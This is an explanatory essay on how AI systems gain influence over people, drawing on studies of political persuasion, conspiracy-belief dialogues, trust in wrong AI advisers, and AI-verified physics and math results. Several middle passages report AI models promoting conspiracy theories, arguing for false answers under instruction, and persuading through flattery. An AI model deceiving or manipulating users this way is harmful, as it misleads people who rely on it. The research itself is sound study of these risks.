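Telling a model to supply facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to supply facts that Hackenburg and colleagues had used in 2025. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 11.0 with the instruction to supply facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the facts instruction (20.3 against 17.4), and across all the models the instruction had no overall advantage.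 With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Conversations with more of this urging changed opinions more, although the model may have urged action mainly on people who were already being persuaded.

### Following the reasons and trusting the facts

People in these experiments could follow the reasons, as informational power requires. But 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and hardly anyone could have checked them at that rate. If people accepted the claims because they thought their partner knew more than they did, the influence was expert power, even though it was presented as an argument.

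The best evidence that AI systems can change opinions by supplying information comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers describe a theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut them. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the 2,190 participants' belief fell by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims they evaluated as true, so an AI system can persuade people without sacrificing accuracy.

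The journal *Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the study's article and published analysis applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently. *Data from*, an archive of corrected data by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, still describes a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. New experiments have also reproduced the immediate effect.

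In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied one feature at a time in conversations with an AI system to find out why the conversations changed participants' beliefs. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and started at about 80.

| What the researchers changed | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
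| The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants heard that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs.

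The version without evidence still described the theory as false. If people had been deferring to the AI as an authority, that claim alone should have influenced them considerably, as the electrician's unexplained instruction influenced the householder. This result supports informational power, but not conclusively, because an expert who offers no evidence also seems less expert, and the AI used stories and emotional appeals instead.

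An argument that answers a person's own reasons changes beliefs more than a list of facts does. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with an AI within days of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with a chat about something else. A list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the AI relied less on evidence and more on reasons for caution when little is known, which people can assess without trusting anyone's facts.

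### Changing the label on the source

Researchers can also separate the two bases by keeping the AI's instructions the same and changing what people believe about it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference. The expert label may not have been very convincing, since only 45% of the people who were given it clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

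In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points among those who thought the chatbot was a person, but by only 7.9 among those who knew it was an AI. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that the chatbot was human, which may have exaggerated the gap if suspicious people are also harder to persuade.

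The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, so superior medical knowledge can't explain their advantage. Participants saw them as more neutral than the AI, and people who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. Trust in the partner's honesty, rather than in their knowledge, seems to have mattered here.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tried to weaken that trust. In their study, 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest version of the warning, which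 therefore reduced the AI's influence by 28%. Participants who read that version also wrote more and argued back more.

The influence can't be divided into 28% expert power and the rest informational, because not everyone believed the warning, and someone can suspect a source of bias while still accepting most of its facts. But an effect that depended entirely on trust in the AI should have shrunk more. Three experiments that Costello and colleagues pooled for *Just the Facts* provide similar evidence. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still changed theirs by 10.7 points.

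So the AI's influence seems to be mostly informational, but it depends on facts that people take on trust. People can accept these facts without thinking of the source as an expert. In the contest with the debaters, nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they accepted claims from both. Specific, relevant claims may be convincing in themselves when there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

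### The same method in the service of a falsehood

If people accept plausible facts without checking them, an AI should be able to argue them into a false belief as well as out of one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, than people who heard the case against it.

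Standard GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it remained effective against the theories, but the rise in belief when it promoted them shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all. A later model, GPT-5.2, mostly failed to promote the theories even without this instruction and often argued against them, while versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted them effectively.

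Checking facts is not enough, because 4.6 points of the effect remained when most of the AI's claims were true. The AI could still be somewhat persuasive by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A participant who looked up each claim could have confirmed most of them and still reached a false conclusion. To use information well, people also need some idea of what the agent has left out.

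After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Because the correction both discredited the AI and supplied better reasons, we can't tell from this result whether the earlier increase in belief came from trust in the AI or from its arguments.

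### After a month and after ten

Influence that works through reasons should be able to last without the agent. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained a month later. In the study with the debaters, researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

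The small effect that remained after ten months suggests that people had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, even though its long, fast messages may have left people less time to think critically, and Chaiken's work suggests that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner.

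The effects of the conspiracy conversations seem to have lasted better, with no substantial loss after two months. The experiments in *Just the Facts* measured belief immediately after the conversation, so they help explain why people changed their minds but not why the change lasted. The subject may explain the difference, because a believer who learns why a supposed piece of evidence is wrong may rarely hear it defended again, whereas someone who changes their mind about taxes or immigration will soon hear the other side. Nobody has tested this explanation by tracking the effects of both kinds of conversation over the same period.

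The evidence that the effect also carries over to new events is mixed. Two months after the conversations about the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found near him again. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. But conversations about Kirk's assassination had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting in Michigan soon afterwards.

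### From opinions to signatures

Nearly all these results are opinions that paid participants reported on a screen. Outside a study, few people may be willing to spend 14 minutes reading dense arguments about a policy they oppose. Even those who do may not act on a change of mind.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

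Supplying information helped the AI change opinions but does not explain its success at getting signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act. In the first experiment, the versions of the AI that taught people most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no better at getting signatures (−0.15). This fits Albarracín and colleagues' finding that teaching people facts does little to change behavior. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

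Facts about what an action will achieve may be more useful. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 explained what donations to Save the Children accomplish, and participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

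In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted a theory, belief rose by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguing against a theory cut that share by about 24 points. People whose belief had strengthened were mostly no more willing to say so in public, which is the reverse of surface compliance.

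## Expert power and the other bases open to AI

When an AI system gives reasons for a claim, people can judge those reasons. Often, though, people just want the answer, such as whether they can take two medicines together or how much tax they owe. If they accept the answer because they think the AI knows, the AI has expert power over them.

### A record that forecasters can see

Hurricane forecasters have had good opportunities to test how accurate an AI's predictions are. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in June 2025. Traditional "dynamical" models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, whereas AI models learn patterns from large datasets. Forecasters can't easily follow the reasons behind an AI model's prediction, so the model's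 influence depends largely on its results.

A paper in *Nature* found that DeepMind's three-day forecasts were as accurate on average as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October 2026 conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. During 2026 the center added the model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine the forecasts of several models.

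The center's specialists still make the final decision. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The specialists decide which models suit each storm and look at live data from aircraft and satellites. They know enough to overrule a model, and they can soon see from what the storm does whether they were right to.

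### When nobody marks the answers

Most people who ask an AI for advice get little feedback on whether it was good. Someone who follows its advice on a mortgage may wait years for the result, and even then may not know how much the advice affected it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when feedback is missing in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

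In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 tricky two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first two experiments, they got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

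The fifth question in the first two experiments was one the student had been unsure about, and the AI argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong. Some students in that experiment saw only a one-line message stating the answer instead of having a conversation.

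| Share who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third experiment, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third experiment, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Third experiment, one-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Third experiment, one-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

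With feedback, students learned to distrust a bad adviser, but not completely. The researchers estimate that about 40% of students in the first experiment would have switched by chance, so an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row still changed some minds. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference in any of the comparisons.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and falls when they see it make mistakes. The first two experiments fit this well, because students who had no feedback on the AI's accuracy followed it almost as often as those who had seen it get everything right. The third experiment fits less well. Students were 95% confident in their own answers on average, and the AI persuaded 67% of those who had seen it succeed but only 38% of those who had no feedback. A good record may therefore matter most when the AI contradicts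 something people think they know.

The one-line answers isolate expert power best because they contained no reasons. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds that students would accept a one-line answer by about five, and the odds that a conversation would persuade them by about eight. The difference between the two effects was not significant. Conversations were more persuasive overall, which suggests that the AI's arguments had an effect beyond that of its expert power. But the instructions described the one-line message as a hint from an "experimental" AI assistant, which may have made it less convincing.

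In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People followed GPT-5 on the last question 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. The human advisers had no special knowledge, however, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they themselves had rejected. The experiment therefore shows little about how AI compares with a doctor or an accountant.

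### Giving up "I don't know"

The students in these experiments had to choose an answer. Outside an experiment, people can also decide that they don't know enough to have an opinion, which protects them from bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that this protection nearly disappears when an AI offers an answer.

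Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people who had no AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

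The advice also made people more confident and less accurate. In the third experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Those with AI available and no money at stake were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without it.

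Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Those without AI were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the questions, which works out to an average loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. Those with AI were right 17% of the time and declined only 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents.

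Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they declined rose from 2% to 8%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and had much the same effect.

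These results show how readily people replace their own uncertainty with an AI's answer. They don't measure how often AI misleads people, because newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly. The participants had no track record by which to judge the AI, and film trivia gave them little reason to think hard. People may be more cautious about their health or savings, although they may also feel a greater need for help.

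Outside the laboratory, people may ask an AI out of habit before considering who else could help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Most used AI mainly to get things done. Those who gave it up for two weeks said they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given the AI, and they spent more time socializing in person. The study didn't test whether people believed the AI more because they used it often. But someone who stops asking colleagues loses a chance to hear from them that the AI is wrong.

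### Physicists who found their own mistakes

Even an expert may have the knowledge to check an AI's answers only in one narrow field. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics whose answers nobody could guess or look up. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

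GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes. But when the researchers consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

The specialists could go back over their own work and find the error, so their reasons for changing their minds didn't depend on Astra's reputation. This was informational power. But for a physicist in another field who hears about it, the result is part of Astra's track record and a good reason to accept its next calculation without checking it. The same event can therefore give an AI informational power over a few people and expert power over many others.

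The specialists could also compare Astra's solution with their own, and they could see from the disagreement where to look. A researcher who asks an AI for a result that nobody has calculated before has no other solution to compare it with.

Errors may also become harder to notice as models improve. Weaker models in the study made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler ones. In one case, it used the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. As errors become rarer, people have better reason to trust a model, but they need more skill to catch the errors that remain.

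Astra's expertise in calculation doesn't extend to all of physics. Chandra and colleagues say that current systems are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, though they base this on their own experience, not measurements. A physicist could sensibly accept Astra's calculation and ignore its opinion about what to calculate next.

### A proof that doesn't depend on the prover

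In mathematics, people can sometimes accept an AI's result without relying on the AI's track record. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled without errors, it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof. None of these grounds concerns who or what wrote the proof, so neither a poor record nor a great reputation would have changed the result.

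Other mathematicians ran their own checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported on the day of the release that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, ran a separate checker without errors, and published the scripts so anyone could repeat the work.

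People accepted the result before they understood the reasons, so this is not quite informational power as Raven described it. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. For now, most people who accept the proof are trusting the checking programs and the people who wrote them. But different people wrote several of these programs independently, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

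Few questions that people put to an AI can be settled this way. No program can check every step from a patient's symptoms to the right treatment. Giving reasons doesn't necessarily help either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. It also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers. Sources may help because people can check them without relying on the AI, whereas an explanation may only add more claims from the AI.

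### Bases that someone has to hand over

The claim that advanced AI will mainly hold expert and informational power rests first on how little these two bases require. An AI can inform and advise people without an office, property or any means of force, as the persuasion experiments showed. It can also win trust quickly. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in their first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisers. AI expertise is also cheap enough, at less than $3 for a day's worth of physics, to reach far more people than any human expert could advise.

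Reward and coercive power are harder for an AI to get because somebody has to give it control over things people want or fear. For example, a warehouse could let an AI assign shifts and rate workers. The AI could then reward a worker with good hours or punish her with bad ones, but only until the firm disconnected it. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment, an algorithm controlled workers' pay because the researchers had given it that role.

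However, firms have reasons to give an AI this control, including its expertise. Suppose an AI recommends which employees to dismiss, and the manager accepts every recommendation because the earlier ones seemed sound. An employee who knows how the manager decides has as much reason to fear the AI's rating as she once had to fear the manager's. The AI's expert power over the manager has given it coercive power over employees, though its official role is still only to advise.

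Legitimate power can also develop from expertise. The hurricane center added DeepMind's model to its official procedures after the model had performed well. This still falls well short of authority, because the specialists can ignore the model. If the center required them to publish the model's forecast unless a superior approved an exception, a specialist who distrusted the model might still follow it out of duty. That duty would also apply to any replacement model, even one with no track record.

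Referent power is a more direct problem for the claim, because an AI doesn't need an office, property or force to have it either. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, also found that more than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and that most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

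AI companionship is closer to Kelman's identification than to Raven's referent power, because people can have a companion without wanting to be like it. Almost half of young Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and medium was the most common rating in most countries. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's findings can't show whether AI companionship caused it or how much influence the companions had.

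Of the young people, 82% had used AI to look things up and 68% had asked it for advice, more than twice as many as had used it for companionship. These figures support the claim as a description of how people use AI now. But the bases can operate together. In Jones and colleagues' conversations about physics and probability, flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. That is only a correlation, but it suggests some of what looks like expert power comes from being pleasant.

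The claim therefore better describes how an AI's influence is likely to begin than which bases of power it will hold later. An AI can gain expert, informational and referent power through conversation alone. Others must grant it reward, coercive and position power, but its expertise gives them a reason to do so.

### Influence without threats

A trusted adviser doesn't need to monitor or punish people, and they seek its advice voluntarily. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, nobody checked whether participants followed the AI, and nobody rewarded them for doing so. Some lost money by following it, yet they still seldom said "I don't know".

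Trusted advice also provokes little resistance. Participants in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment rated GPT-5 as more likeable and more reliable than the human advisers, even though it had argued against their answer in the last conversation. An adviser that hardly anyone resents may therefore have as much power, by Cartwright's measure, as a manager who makes serious threats.

An AI that never threatens anyone may still have a great deal of power. To find out how much, researchers have to compare what people do after getting its advice with what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 people ask an AI whether to see a doctor, and 90 do what it recommends. If 80 of those 90 would have done the same anyway, the AI has changed 10 decisions. If 60 out of 100 people follow another AI's advice, and 20 of those 60 would have made the same choice anyway, it has changed 40 decisions. Counting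 how often people follow an AI's advice would make the first one look more powerful.

Someone other than the AI may also be using its expert power. Jones and colleagues had told the AI which answers to defend, so the students' trust in it served the researchers' purposes. Students who received feedback noticed that the unhelpful AI was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely. A company or government that controlled a popular AI's instructions could exploit the same trust, and the AI's users might attribute the results to ordinary errors.

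Expert power has weaknesses that coercion doesn't. A manager who can dismiss people keeps that power after giving a foolish order, but an adviser whose mistakes become obvious loses influence. In the third experiment, the share of students who followed the AI was 46 percentage points lower if they had seen it fail four times than if they had seen it succeed. An expert also has no power over someone who understands the advice but doesn't want to take it. These weaknesses limit an AI only where people find out about its mistakes and feel free to refuse.

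### When following the advice is sensible

People who defer to a good adviser also benefit from the advice. A town that relies on a better hurricane forecast may gain a day to evacuate, and a worse forecast would not make anyone there freer. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and they used wrong advice because deferring to good advice would have been sensible.

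*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that can be used to estimate the benefit. The AI gave correct advice 75% of the time, and some participants saw the advice in a richer form than others.

| | Simplest version | Richer version |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was correct | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Treated the advice correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

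The last row combines the other two, giving three times as much weight to the cases where the AI was right. The richer version made people follow the AI more often but no better at telling good advice from bad. They still benefited because the advice was usually good, but they would have done better by following it every time, which would have made them right in 75% of cases.

This benefit depends entirely on how reliable the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the richer version would lower the last row from about 50% to 46%. The two versions would give equal results with an AI that was right about 47% of the time. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who received no feedback couldn't have known which kind of AI they had, so those who followed the reliable one benefited by luck.

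Deference is well founded when people have some evidence of reliability beyond their own impression, though others can collect that evidence for them. A family deciding whether to evacuate can rely on specialists who have compared the model's forecasts with many storms, and a mathematician can rely on colleagues who checked the Riemann proof. Research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* also found that people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile or when they were prompted to think it over, although they liked the systems that made them think less.

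Even well-founded deference to an AI may make its later work harder to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculations like the ones in their study used to make good first projects for young physicists. A student can still work through one as an exercise, but no longer has to in order to get the result. If fewer students learn to do these calculations, fewer physicists will be able to find the mistake when an AI gets one wrong.
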